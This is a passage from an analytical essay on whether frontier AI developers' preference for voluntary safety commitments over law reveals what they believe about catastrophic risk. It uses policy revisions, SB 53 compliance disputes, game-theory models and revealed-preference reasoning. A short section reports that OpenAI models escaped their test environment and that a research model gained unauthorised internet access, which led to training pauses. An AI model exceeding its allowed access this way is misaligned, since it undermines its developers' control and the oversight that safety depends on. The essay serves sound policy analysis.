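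By late 2026 Anthropic had gone further than anything agreed at Bletchley. Amodei had committed the company to "embedded evaluators", outside examiners with employee-like access, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that it has begun working with them. None of the American frontier laws requires this. It is the sort of precaution that counts as evidence under the test of belief, though the arrangement is voluntary and the company can presumably end it.

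### Promises to pause, and their revisions

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It set capability levels and safeguards for each. The company promised to pause training if it could not put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level, regardless of what rivals were doing. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which was that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

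Anthropic's policy was at version 3.4 by July 2026. Some of the early revisions loosened its requirements. In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the maximum interval between full assessments from three months to six, on the grounds that frequent testing crowded out better testing. In May 2025 it removed sophisticated insiders from the list of thieves its stricter security standard had to stop, arguing that the few employees able to steal a model did not much affect the risk from biological weapons. That reasoning may have been sound, but Anthropic relaxed the standard in the same month that it first applied it to a model and so had to meet it.

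The largest change came on 24 February 2026. The new version separated what Anthropic would do regardless of its competitors from what it thought the whole industry should do, and the company said it could not commit to the industry-wide measures by itself. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons: tests had proved too ambiguous to show whether a model had crossed a threshold, the political mood in Washington had turned against regulation, and some of the planned safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. It cited a RAND report which found that security good enough to stop the most capable states was "currently not possible".

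An appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) contains the current rules on delaying "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. If Anthropic has a clear lead, it will delay such a model until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead. If all its close competitors can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

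But neither promise applies if a competitor is six weeks behind and has poor safeguards. In that case, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" a pause. People worried about AI fear this kind of race most, and the company no longer promises to stop if it happens. Anthropic argues that stopping would give the lead to the least careful developer. It conceded that such a race had not yet happened when it dropped the promise.

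People disagree about whether this broke a promise. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it did, and that some now consider all such commitments worthless. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its policy, and it published its reasons, as the Seoul text allows. But the Seoul promise not to develop a model with intolerable risk had no exception for careless rivals, and the new policy is hard to reconcile with it.

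The rewrite is less useful as evidence that Anthropic doesn't believe in the danger. Anthropic could have kept the old promise and defined the higher safety levels so loosely that it would always comply. It says it considered this and rejected it as contrary to the spirit of the policy. If it thought the danger was imaginary, it would have had little reason to give up a reassuring promise that it never expected to have to keep.

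OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already made some of their precautions depend on what rivals do. Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has allowed the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first check that relaxing them did not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm, and would announce any change. Google DeepMind said in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

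These conditions fit the prisoner's dilemma that Wildeford described. They also make the companies' opposition to law harder to defend, because a law that bound their rivals would meet the conditions.

Zhu measured how often such revisions weaken a framework and how openly companies make them. He compared 12 pairs of consecutive versions and traced 710 commitments from one to the next. About 75% of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. He then checked whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision would have learned of each important change. Companies properly identified about 36% of these changes, hinted at another 34% and left out 30%. They left 70% of weakening changes unclear, compared with 52% of strengthening changes.

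The 75% figure is probably somewhat too high, because Zhu counted changes that made a commitment stricter in one respect and looser in another as weakenings. A language model did the first round of coding, and no person other than Zhu checked it independently. Companies also differ a good deal in how they disclose revisions. Anthropic has published a marked-up comparison for every revision of its policy since May 2025, while xAI has published no account of any of its four revisions.

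Events in the second half of 2026 tested one of Anthropic's thresholds, which concerns AI doubling the pace of AI progress. On 8 July the company revised the definition so that steady progress would not cross the threshold, even if progress would have been much slower without AI. METR reviewed the unredacted text of the company's August risk report and calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from its figures. METR thought the public version understated the acceleration. It considered a crossing by 15 July plausible, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned against that view.

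On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had now met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom. Once the threshold is met, the policy calls for Anthropic to monitor internal AI development closely, research better security and publish risk reports for outside review, but it includes no automatic pause. A sceptic can point out that the company redefined the threshold shortly before reaching it. But Anthropic declared the threshold met before the evidence required it to, and METR could challenge the August figures only because the company had shown them to it.

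### Precautions that no law required

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some of their work in 2026 without a legal order. Axios reported that on 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. From 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI stopped all training and evaluation of its most capable models. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* explains that a research model had gained limited access to the internet. When training resumed, the most advanced runs had no live internet connection, and OpenAI introduced a formal safety review before a model could move from research to use by staff.

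Eleven days without frontier training is a significant setback for a company in a close race. But both pauses came after OpenAI's models had escaped their test environment in July, and a company that cared only about its reputation or legal exposure would also have wanted to fix the problem. The pauses are better evidence that OpenAI takes loss of control seriously after it happens than that it would stop training beforehand.

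Anthropic's delay was more clearly a precaution. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had delayed training its next generation of models by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). The company could extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, instead described a pause in the general release of new advanced models.

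Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. One morning's trading can't show what the delay will cost, but it weakens any claim that the company made an obvious sacrifice. The staff transfers are stronger evidence of one. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work, and it was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models.

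Amodei also wants the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer uses a much more powerful model to help build the next one. On its own, Anthropic will try a wait of only 14 days. The difference gives a rough idea of how cautious the company thinks it can be while its rivals are free to carry on.

Smaller goals have been easier to meet. Anthropic aimed to find ways around its own biological weapons safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company reached this target on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. Anthropic graded the result itself, but it had at least published the goal and deadline beforehand.

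### Compliance with SB 53

Since January 2026, SB 53 has made part of this voluntary system law. Large developers must follow their published frameworks and send risk assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). If enforceability determines whether companies comply, they should comply better with SB 53 than with the White House promises.

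The best-documented dispute concerns OpenAI, which published a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to satisfy the law. In it, the company promised to assign each new model one of three risk tiers in each of four areas: cyberattacks, weapons such as biological and nuclear ones, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the company published no tiers for any of them.

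The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking the law at least three times. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework and rated Astra "critical" for hacking, the highest level. But according to the Midas Project, that framework does not assess loss of control, the danger that OpenAI's models had demonstrated in July.

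OpenAI may have done the missing assessment privately, or it may read its framework as allowing the older ratings in place of the tiers. But if the Midas Project is right, OpenAI, which scored highest on the White House promises, failed to follow its own rules four months after publishing them, even though it could be fined for that. The fine is small enough that the lapse looks more like carelessness about paperwork than a calculated saving. It is still awkward for a company that calls loss of control a grave risk, since publishing a tier would have taken almost no work.

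Anthropic keeps a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for legal purposes, with a list of changes covering four versions between December 2025 and July 2026. Zhu found that the company had withdrawn the three earlier texts, so readers cannot check the list against them. SB 53 requires developers to justify a change, but that duty does not oblige them to list each alteration.

These cases are too few to show whether companies obey the law more reliably than they keep promises, but the law does give someone the power to check whether a company has complied. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026) describes SB 53 as trusting developers to design their own precautions while giving public bodies the means to verify them, and adds that California still needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate. When a company stayed silent, Wang and colleagues could only record a zero, whereas California's attorney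 general could use discovery to learn whether anyone at OpenAI assessed Astra for loss of control.

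## How much can the choice tell an observer about belief?

The critics assume that a developer would want the law if it feared catastrophe and thought the law would reduce the danger. Working through Wildeford's prisoner's dilemma with numbers shows why this assumption is plausible and where it fails.

### Two companies in a race

Suppose two developers, A and B, each decide whether to be careful or to rush. The payoffs below cover everything a company cares about, including its fear of disaster. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

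| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A rushes | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Rushing earns A one point more than being careful whatever B does: 4 instead of 3 if B is careful, and 1 instead of 0 if B rushes. The same is true for B, so both rush and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both were careful. A promise to be careful doesn't change these payoffs, so both still rush.

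A fine of 2 for rushing changes the result. A lone rusher then gets 2 instead of 4, and two rushers get −1 each, so a company does better by taking care whatever the other does. Any fine above 1 has this effect if a company that rushes is certain to pay it. If an authority catches only one rusher in ten, the fine has to be above 10. *To regulate or not* (2019), an earlier model of an AI race, treats the chance that others discover a developer's carelessness as a simple form of regulation. With a large enough fine, neither company rushes, so neither pays, and each is 2 points better off than it was without the law.

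Both companies in this game should lobby for the law. Amodei has made a similar case. According to *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults* (Frazier, 2026), Amodei wants both voluntary action by companies and government rules "that bind everyone", with the rules reserved for problems that companies can't solve separately.

The game assumes that both companies would rather both be careful than both rush, but a company that sees no danger may prefer the race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two unsafe developers earn 2 points each per round, while two safe ones earn 1 each. With no risk of disaster, each company expects 68 points over a whole race if both are always unsafe and 59 if both are always safe, including an equal share of the prize. Neither would then gain from a law requiring both to be safe.

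The calculation changes if an unsafe company might lose everything. Once that risk is above about 13%, the expected 68 points fall below 59, and both companies would do better if both were safe. With these payoffs, a company that put the risk at 5% would oppose a law that slowed everyone, while a company that put it at 20% would want one. The critics' reasoning is most convincing in this case, because the two companies differ only in their beliefs about the risk.

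### When trust is enough, and when a rival is out of reach

Greater fear of disaster can also make law less necessary. Suppose that a company that rushes alone in the first game gets 2 instead of 4, because it would also suffer in the disaster it makes more likely. Each company now does best by copying its rival. If the rival is careful, being careful gets it 3 and rushing gets it 2. If the rival rushes, rushing gets it 1 and being careful gets it 0. A company should therefore be careful if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to be careful. A promise that both companies believe could then be enough to keep them both careful.

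*The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper on a possible race between the United States and China to build superintelligence, calls this situation a trust dilemma. In its example, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a lone racer gets 2 and its rival gets 0. (The printed table swaps the last two numbers, but the definition of the game requires this order.) With these numbers, a side should hold back if it thinks the other is more than one-ninth likely to do the same. Each side needs less trust to hold back when a race would be worse for everyone.

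A developer could be very afraid of AI and still think promises were enough, as long as it believed its rivals were just as afraid. But *The Manhattan Trap* treats a public statement as a relatively weak form of commitment. Verification lets each side see what the other is doing without changing the payoffs. A developer that relied on trust should therefore want outsiders to inspect its rivals, even if it didn't want anyone to fine them. The 2026 Joint Commitment provides for outside audits, but the reports go to each company's own board.

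*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) gives developers another respectable reason to prefer commitments. In its model of a development race, punishing all risk-taking can do harm because some risks are worth taking. Companies do better if they can choose whether to sign a safety agreement and only those that break one are punished. But signatories in the model face sanctions from one another or from an institution. The model therefore supports binding pledges, and the White House and Seoul pledges were not binding.

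A developer may also oppose a law because it doesn't bind a rival. In the first game, if B is in another country and will rush whatever happens, A gets 1 by rushing too. A law that binds only A would force it to be careful and leave it with 0, so A opposes the law. Companies may also move to escape burdensome rules (*Trust AI Regulation?*, 2024), which could put more rivals beyond the law's reach.

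*The Manhattan Trap* illustrates this reasoning with a numerical example. The United States believes that if it builds a superintelligence, there is a 10% chance it will lose control of it, which would threaten human survival. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build one, and it considers Chinese dominance no better than a loss of control. It therefore builds the system despite the risk. A company that distrusted its rivals as deeply could reason in the same way.

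However, this excuse can fail if the fear is great enough. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that can pause or race, where racing carries a 15% risk of a catastrophe that ruins both. Depending on how bad the catastrophe would be compared with the prize, the states both race, both pause, or would both pause if they trusted each other. In a fourth case, the leader pauses because it has a good chance of winning anyway, while the state behind it keeps racing. The temptation to race is greatest when the two are level. A foreign rival is therefore a better excuse for a developer in a close race than for one with a comfortable lead, and for moderate fear than for extreme fear.

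### What a preference for promises reveals

Four quantities determine whether a developer should prefer a particular law to voluntary rules. Let *p* be the developer's estimate of the chance of catastrophe under voluntary rules, and *e* the share of that risk it thinks the law would remove. Let *L* be the developer's own loss in a catastrophe, and *C* what the law would cost it in staff, delays and lost business.

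Under voluntary rules the developer expects to lose *pL*. Under the law it expects to lose *p*(1 − *e*)*L* + *C*, because the risk is smaller but it has to bear the cost of the law. It prefers voluntary rules when *pL* is the smaller of the two, which simplifies to:

*p* × *e* × *L* < *C*

Suppose a catastrophe would cost the developer $1,000 billion and the law would cost it $2 billion. The table shows how the result depends on the developer's opinion of the law.

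| Share of the risk that the law would remove | The developer prefers voluntary rules if it puts the chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 50% | below 0.4% |
| 5% | below 4% |
| 1% | below 20% |
| 0.5% | below 40% |
| 0.1% | at any level |

An observer who knew both dollar figures and saw the developer oppose the law could conclude that *p* × *e* was below 0.2%, but *p* itself could still be low or high. The developer might think that catastrophe is 3% likely and that the law would remove 5% of the risk, or that catastrophe is 35% likely and that the law would remove 0.5% of it. It would oppose the law in either case, although most people would call a company with the second view frightened.

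If the developer thinks the law would make things worse, for example by handing the lead to a careless rival, *e* is negative. Greater fear would then make the developer oppose the law more strongly.

Opposition to a cheap law is more revealing only if the law would also do some good. A law that cost the developer $10 million and removed 0.01% of the risk would be worth supporting only if the developer put the chance of catastrophe above 10%. A developer would reveal the most about its beliefs by opposing a cheap law that it considered effective. OpenAI's letter about SB 1047 is not such a case, because the company argued that state regulation would weaken protection against the worst harms.

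The formula uses the developer's own loss, which is much smaller than society's because a company can't lose more than it is worth. Suppose society would lose 1,000 times as much as the developer, or $1,000 trillion, which is less than ten years of the world's economic output. If the law removes 0.5% of the risk and costs society the same $2 billion, society should want it whenever the chance of catastrophe is above 0.04%, but the developer should want it only if the chance is above 40%. If the chance is between those figures, a selfish company that assessed the risk perfectly would oppose a law that society should want.

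*Both eyes open* (2023), a model of AI companies and their regulators, has a similar "dilemma zone". Companies choose safety by themselves when the risks are high enough, but at lower risks society can still want them to be safe even though unsafe development benefits them more.

A catastrophe could kill a company's executives and their families, so they have more to lose than the company's money. If they count this, *L* is larger, and at ten times the original figure, the 40% threshold falls to 4%. This helps the critics, though an observer would need to know whether executives were weighing these personal losses or only their investors' money.

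The amount a developer expects a law to cost can also depend on how likely it thinks a disaster is. Suppose a law's only cost to a company would be $10 billion in damages after a disaster the company could survive. A company that put the chance of such a disaster at 0.1% would expect to pay $10 million, and one that put it at 10% would expect to pay $1 billion. The company more worried about disaster therefore has more reason to resist the law. Anthropic made nearly the same point in 2024, when it told legislators that people sceptical of the danger could accept liability. So opposition to the liability in SB 1047 could, if anything, suggest that a company took the danger seriously.

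Ambition has a similar effect. Someone who thinks AI will soon be enormously powerful has reason to expect both greater dangers and greater profits. If this belief raises *p* from 1% to 20% and the cost of delay from $2 billion to $40 billion, both sides of the formula grow twentyfold and the company's preference stays the same. A sceptic who thought AI was a passing fashion would give up little by accepting the law. The critics tend to treat fear as separate from ambition, but for these companies both probably come from the same belief.

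### Inferring beliefs and values together

Economists have argued about this kind of inference since 1938, when Paul Samuelson tried to rebuild the theory of consumer demand on choices alone. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) recounts that Samuelson wanted to remove utility, the satisfaction people get from goods, because nobody seemed able to measure it. Economists later showed how to infer a ranking of the options from consistent choices.

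Consistency here means that someone who chooses X when Y is available does not choose Y and reject X from another set that contains both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a sensible person breaking this rule. A visitor prefers staying for tea to going home, but leaves in a hurry when the host offers a choice of tea or cocaine, having learned something about the host from the extra option. Similarly, a developer might accept an audit from one legislature but reject the same audit from another that was also discussing shutdown powers, because the developer took the discussion as a hint of what might come next.

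Beck also describes the common objection that nobody can infer preferences from choices without knowing what the chooser believes. Someone who eats a spoonful of wasabi may have thought it was avocado. Critics of AI developers face the reverse problem. They want to infer what the companies believe, so they have to know what the companies value, and they usually assume that avoiding catastrophe is the companies' top priority.

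Leonard Savage (1954) showed how an observer might infer beliefs and values together. From enough consistent choices between bets, he could assign a person a single set of probabilities and a scale of values. Suppose someone would rather have a ticket that pays $100 if it rains tomorrow than one that pays $100 if it snows. An observer can conclude that they think rain is more likely only if $100 is worth the same to them in either kind of weather. If they would need the money more in the rain, they might choose the rain ticket while expecting snow.

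*Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2025) gives the example of a paralysed man who may or may not recover. An observer wants to know how likely his wife thinks recovery is. Because she loves him, money is worth more to her if he recovers. In a 2023 version, Tsakas supposes that she is indifferent between buying and not buying insurance that costs $10,000 and pays out $100,000 if he stays paralysed.

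If money is worth the same to her in both cases, her indifference means that she puts the chance of continued paralysis at 10%. If money is worth twice as much to her when he recovers, the same indifference means about 18%, and if it is worth nine times as much, 50%. Any set of choices that fits one combination of probabilities and values fits other combinations equally well. Savage knew about this problem and wrote to the economist Robert Aumann that he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along."

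Human extinction is an extreme case because money is worth nothing to anyone afterwards. Even a person who was certain of extinction would have no reason to buy insurance that paid out when it happened. A safety law is meant to prevent the loss, but part of its cost is profit that the company could enjoy only if humanity survived. If the $2 billion matters only in that case, a developer who thinks the law would remove 0.5% of the risk should support it once *p* is above about 29%, rather than 40%. If the company values money this way, its opposition therefore implies less fear of extinction.

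Tsakas proposes a way around the problem. Suppose the husband joins a drug trial in which he has a 50% chance of getting the drug and otherwise gets a placebo, and nobody tells his wife which. Once she knows whether he has recovered, she doesn't care which he took, so her bets on which it was are reliable evidence of what she believes. Suppose she puts the chance that he took the drug at 75% if he recovered and at one third if he didn't. Only one pair of beliefs fits both answers, a 60% chance of recovery with the drug and a 20% chance without it, and the second figure is the one the observer wanted.

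This method would be hard to use with AI executives. It relies on bets on a side question that would still matter to the bettor if the catastrophe happened, and nobody can collect on a bet after extinction. It could work for smaller disasters, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a country's hospitals, if executives were willing to take part, but those whose companies lobby on the issue have obvious reasons to refuse.

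Philosophers disagree about how serious the problem is in general. *Do Bets Reveal Beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2017) argues that any complete solution needs evidence beyond choices. *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli, 2019) rejects the view that observers can solve the problem only when the chooser can influence what happens. Developers have such influence, because their precautions affect how likely a catastrophe is. Their spending on precautions is therefore useful evidence alongside their lobbying, and so are any internal records that a lawsuit uncovers.

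Sen (1973), in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference*, criticised even the inference from choice to preference. According to *Preference, Deliberation and Satisfaction* (2017), he argued that the preferences people reveal by choosing need not be for what makes them better off. A lobbyist may oppose a bill out of habit, or because the rest of the industry does, without working out whether the company would gain from it.

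In a game, where the outcome also depends on what others choose, a company's choice is even weaker evidence of what it wants. Each company in the two-company game rushes, although it would much rather that both were careful. Hausman (2000), in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, argues that game theory shows this problem so clearly that economists should abandon revealed preference. Lobbying is also a game. A developer that campaigns for a safety law may annoy its investors and the White House, while its rivals get the same protection without campaigning. A developer could therefore want the law and still leave the campaigning to others.

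### A company is many people

The discussion so far treats a developer as if it had one mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many philosophers deny that institutions have mental states, though an observer can still describe an institution's behaviour as a series of choices. If those philosophers are right, "what OpenAI believes" is shorthand for the beliefs of many people, some of whom have more say than others.

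Suppose three executives put the chance of catastrophe at 2%, 5% and 50%, and a law is worth supporting if the chance is above 10%. Two of the three vote to oppose the law, and the company sends a hostile letter. An outsider who read the letter as one person's view would conclude that the company put the risk below 10%, even though the executives' average estimate is 19% and one of them put it at 50%.

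The company's preferences may not form a consistent ranking. Suppose the head of safety prefers a strict law to a mild one, and a mild one to promises. The head of policy likes a mild law best and a strict one least. The head of finance likes promises best, but prefers a strict law to a mild one because a strict law would at least slow down rivals. By two votes to one, the company prefers a strict law to a mild law, a mild law to promises, and promises to a strict law. Its public position therefore depends on which two options it compares, and that position can change without any executive changing their mind.

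A company's statements may also come from different people, with the chief executive giving interviews about extinction and policy staff and lawyers writing the letters to legislators. A contradiction between an interview and a letter may therefore reflect disagreement inside the company rather than a lie.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Warnings and pledges are evidence too, but they are easier to fake than actions. Cheap talk is a message someone can send without giving anything up or committing to anything. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that cheap talk can still carry information if the sender and the listener want similar things.

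Suppose the true risk from AI is equally likely to be anywhere on a scale from 0 to 1. A developer knows the figure, and a regulator wants rules that match it. The developer wants rules suited to a risk 0.1 lower, and both dislike large mismatches much more than small ones. The regulator can trust the developer to say whether the risk is above or below 0.7, but not to give an exact figure, because the developer would understate it.

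That works because the regulator sets rules for the middle of whichever range the developer reports, which is 0.35 for "below" and 0.85 for "above". A developer that knows the risk is exactly 0.7 wants rules for 0.6, which is equally far from both. It prefers the stricter rules at any higher risk and the looser ones at any lower risk, so it has no reason to lie. If the developer wanted rules for a risk at least 0.25 below the true one, the regulator could learn nothing from what it said.

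How much a listener should trust a developer's warning depends on what the listener thinks the developer wants. A warning of grave danger deserves some trust if the developer wants looser rules, because the warning goes against its interests. It deserves less if the developer wants strict rules that would burden its smaller rivals, as David Sacks suspects of Anthropic.

A costly signal is an act that would be too expensive for a sender of another type to imitate. Michael Spence's 1973 example was education. Suppose employers would pay able workers 2 and others 1 if they could tell them apart, and a year of study costs an able worker 0.5 and anyone else 1. If employers pay 2 only to people with a year and a half of study, able workers will study, because they gain 1 in pay at a cost of 0.75. Other workers won't, because the same study would cost them 1.5. Employers can then identify the able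 workers by their qualification, even if the study taught them nothing useful.

Support for a law can work in the same way. Take the law that costs a developer $2 billion and removes 0.5% of the risk, and suppose that the developer's support would decide whether it passes. A believer who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% gets $1 billion of protection from the law, so supporting it has a net cost of $1 billion. A non-believer who puts the chance at 1% gets only $50 million of protection, so the net cost is $1.95 billion. If seeming sincere would earn the company benefits worth $1.5 billion from customers, recruits and officials, only the believer would support the law. If the benefits were below $1 billion, neither would support it, and if they were above $1.95 billion, both would. A developer's silence is therefore weak evidence of disbelief if seeming sincere would earn it little.

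CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, defines costly signals a little differently, as statements or actions that make the sender lose something if it backs down. Its examples include public commitments to test AI models, which it calls "tying hands". By this definition a pledge is more than cheap talk, because a company that breaks it may damage its reputation. But the signal is weaker when the company has less to lose, and Google lost little when it withdrew its 2018 promise about weapons.

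CSET also describes costs that the sender pays at the start, pays in instalments, or can later recover. Anthropic's transfer of more than 100 people to safety work resembles a cost paid at the start. The cost of research into how models work is easier to recover because the research may also improve the product, so a company that did not fear catastrophe might fund it too.

### Updating on what a developer does

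Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise a probability given new evidence. To apply it, the observer compares how often a believer would act as the developer did with how often a non-believer would.

Suppose there are 200 developers, of whom 100 see a grave risk ("believers") and 100 don't. Without other evidence, an observer should think it 50% likely that a given developer is a believer. If 60% of believers and 90% of non-believers prefer voluntary rules, then 60 of the 150 developers with that preference are believers, or 40%. Learning that a developer prefers voluntary rules therefore lowers the probability that it is a believer from 50% to 40%, which is weak evidence for the critics.

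If only 20% of believers prefer voluntary rules, the group that prefers them contains 20 believers and 90 non-believers, and the probability that a member is a believer falls to 18%. The critics' case therefore depends on whether the share of believers who prefer voluntary rules is closer to 60% or 20%. Many believers will oppose a law that is expensive to follow or that they doubt would work, which makes the higher figure more realistic. Few will oppose an inexpensive law that they agree would work, so opposition to such a law is much stronger evidence of disbelief.

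The result also depends on the observer's initial estimate. Amodei was debating the danger of superintelligence years before Anthropic existed, so an observer might start out 90% confident that he believes in the danger. Opposition to a law would lower that to 86% under the first assumption and 67% under the second. For an executive with no such history, an observer who started at 10% would end at 7% or 2%.

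Repeated opposition adds less evidence than it seems to. On the first assumption, five acts of opposition would lower the probability from 50% to 12%, but only if each was independent evidence. If a company opposed five state bills for one reason, such as a belief that only Congress should regulate AI, an observer would learn almost nothing new from its opposition to the last four.

Signing a pledge is not evidence of belief if believers and non-believers sign equally often. If 95 of the 100 believers and 95 of the 100 non-believers sign, half of the signatories are believers, the same share as among all the developers. Non-believers may even have found the Seoul promise to stop easier to sign than believers did. If 95 non-believers and only 85 believers signed, a signature would lower the probability that a developer is a believer from 50% to about 47%.

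## Do other explanations fit the record better?

A developer that fears catastrophe can still have reasons to oppose a safety law, and the more convincing those reasons are, the less its opposition shows about its beliefs. The science may have been too young for fixed rules, state laws might conflict with each other, or regulation might help foreign rivals. Governments may have proposed only voluntary pledges, or companies may have used pledges to forestall legislation. Each explanation implies that the companies would have behaved in certain ways, so their conduct can be evidence against it.

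### Was the science too young for fixed rules?

Amodei gives the fullest version of this defence in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic already thought future AI might produce biological weapons that could threaten millions of people, or misbehave in ways that threatened humanity, but knew much less about what form these dangers would take, how to test for them or how to reduce them. He argues that a law written then could easily have required useless paperwork and missed the worst risks. Anthropic therefore settled on transparency. Developers would publish their safety procedures and tests and report serious incidents, and legislators could use what they learned to write stricter rules later.

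Amodei says Anthropic has found that when its voluntary policy sets a fixed list of safety requirements for future models, requirements of little value are likely to take up 95% of the effort, while some of the biggest risks turn out not to be on the list. The 95% seems to be an illustration rather than a measurement, but the company did have trouble applying its own framework. It could rewrite that framework in weeks, whereas a legislature might take years to correct a law.

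A developer with this view would likely resist laws that prescribe particular tests or safeguards but accept a duty to follow its own framework. Anthropic behaved this way. It objected to state officials judging safety plans before any harm had occurred but supported SB 53, which mostly holds companies to plans they write themselves.

Anthropic's position also changed with the evidence. In January 2026 Amodei wanted governments to impose "the least burden necessary to get the job done", according to Frazier. By June, after Claude Mythos had shown how well a model could find security flaws, he thought the risks were clear enough to justify binding rules that went beyond transparency.

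Amodei's later account doesn't quite match what he wrote in August 2024, when he warned that transparency rules alone would be too weak. In the essay he also gives a political reason alongside the scientific one: most policymakers then wanted to leave AI alone, and transparency felt like "all that was possible". That was true of Congress but not of California, where both chambers passed SB 1047.

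The defence works less well for the other companies. SB 1047 let each developer write its own safety plan and judged the plan by a standard of reasonable care, which can change as knowledge improves. Only some parts were fixed rules, such as the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and the shutdown requirement. Meta did complain that the bill relied on standards that did not exist, which fits the defence, but OpenAI's letter barely criticised the bill's duties. A year later, SB 53 contained very little that a company could call premature, but OpenAI still sought another way to comply, and trade groups whose members include Google and Meta opposed the bill.

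If companies revise their frameworks because they are learning, they should drop requirements that proved useless and add new ones for dangers they had overlooked. Zhu found that about three quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. Some of those changes could still come from learning, since a cautious first draft will contain unnecessary rules. But a company under pressure from competitors would produce the same pattern.

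### Would state laws conflict?

OpenAI argued against SB 1047 mainly on the grounds that frontier AI was a federal matter and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation. A company that objects only to the patchwork should support an equally strict federal law.

In 2025 the largest companies did not do this. Lobbyists for Google, Meta and others reportedly backed the moratorium on state AI laws, and OpenAI proposed exempting companies from state rules if they voluntarily cooperated with a federal agency. Neither proposal included a federal duty as strict as the state ones.

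OpenAI's later conduct fits the explanation better. Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, reported on 14 September that OpenAI remained the most supportive of bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee. How much this counts in OpenAI's favour depends on whether a resulting bill would match the state laws or mainly override them. Anthropic had also asked for a federal transparency standard, but it supported laws in California, New York and Illinois in the meantime, so the risk of a patchwork of state laws was evidently not enough to make it wait.

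The state laws also conflict less than the word "patchwork" suggests. Two laws conflict in the strict sense when a company cannot obey both. New York's deadline for reporting incidents is normally shorter than California's, so a developer that meets it will usually satisfy both. Complying with several similar laws costs more than complying with one, and future laws might differ more. But when OpenAI raised the patchwork objection to SB 1047 in August 2024, no other state had a frontier safety law that could conflict with it.

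### Would foreign rivals gain?

A six-week delay helps a Chinese competitor equally whether an American company chooses it or a law imposes it. If companies oppose legal duties because they fear foreign rivals, they should be just as reluctant to take voluntary steps that slow them down.

Anthropic and OpenAI have taken such steps. Anthropic delayed training its next models by at least six weeks, and OpenAI stopped its most advanced training for 11 days. Google, Meta and xAI have no well-known delays like these, so the explanation may still hold for them.

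Its defenders can reply that a company can end its own delay as soon as a rival catches up, but would have to wait for a legislature to change a law. That is a fair reason to oppose a compulsory pause, but it hardly applies to SB 53, because a developer can publish a framework and report incidents without slowing down much.

Amodei worries about foreign rivals more than most. In the June essay he compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. But he proposes restricting China's access to advanced chips and coordinating safety rules among democracies, so that American companies can accept regulation without losing their lead. He also wants the law to make companies wait much longer than Anthropic will on its own before they use a powerful new model to help build the next one. An American law would hold back his American rivals but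 not his Chinese ones. If Chinese companies were his main concern, he would have little reason to want the law to require a longer wait.

Several companies have made their promises conditional on what their rivals do. That does fit the explanation, although the conditions apply to American competitors as well.

### Did governments offer anything else?

Accepting a voluntary commitment does not show that a developer preferred it to a legal duty if no such duty was on offer. For much of this period, the national governments that asked for pledges had no law to offer instead. The Biden administration had no statute that let it require safety tests of frontier models in general. It negotiated pledges and said it would pursue legislation, which Congress never passed.

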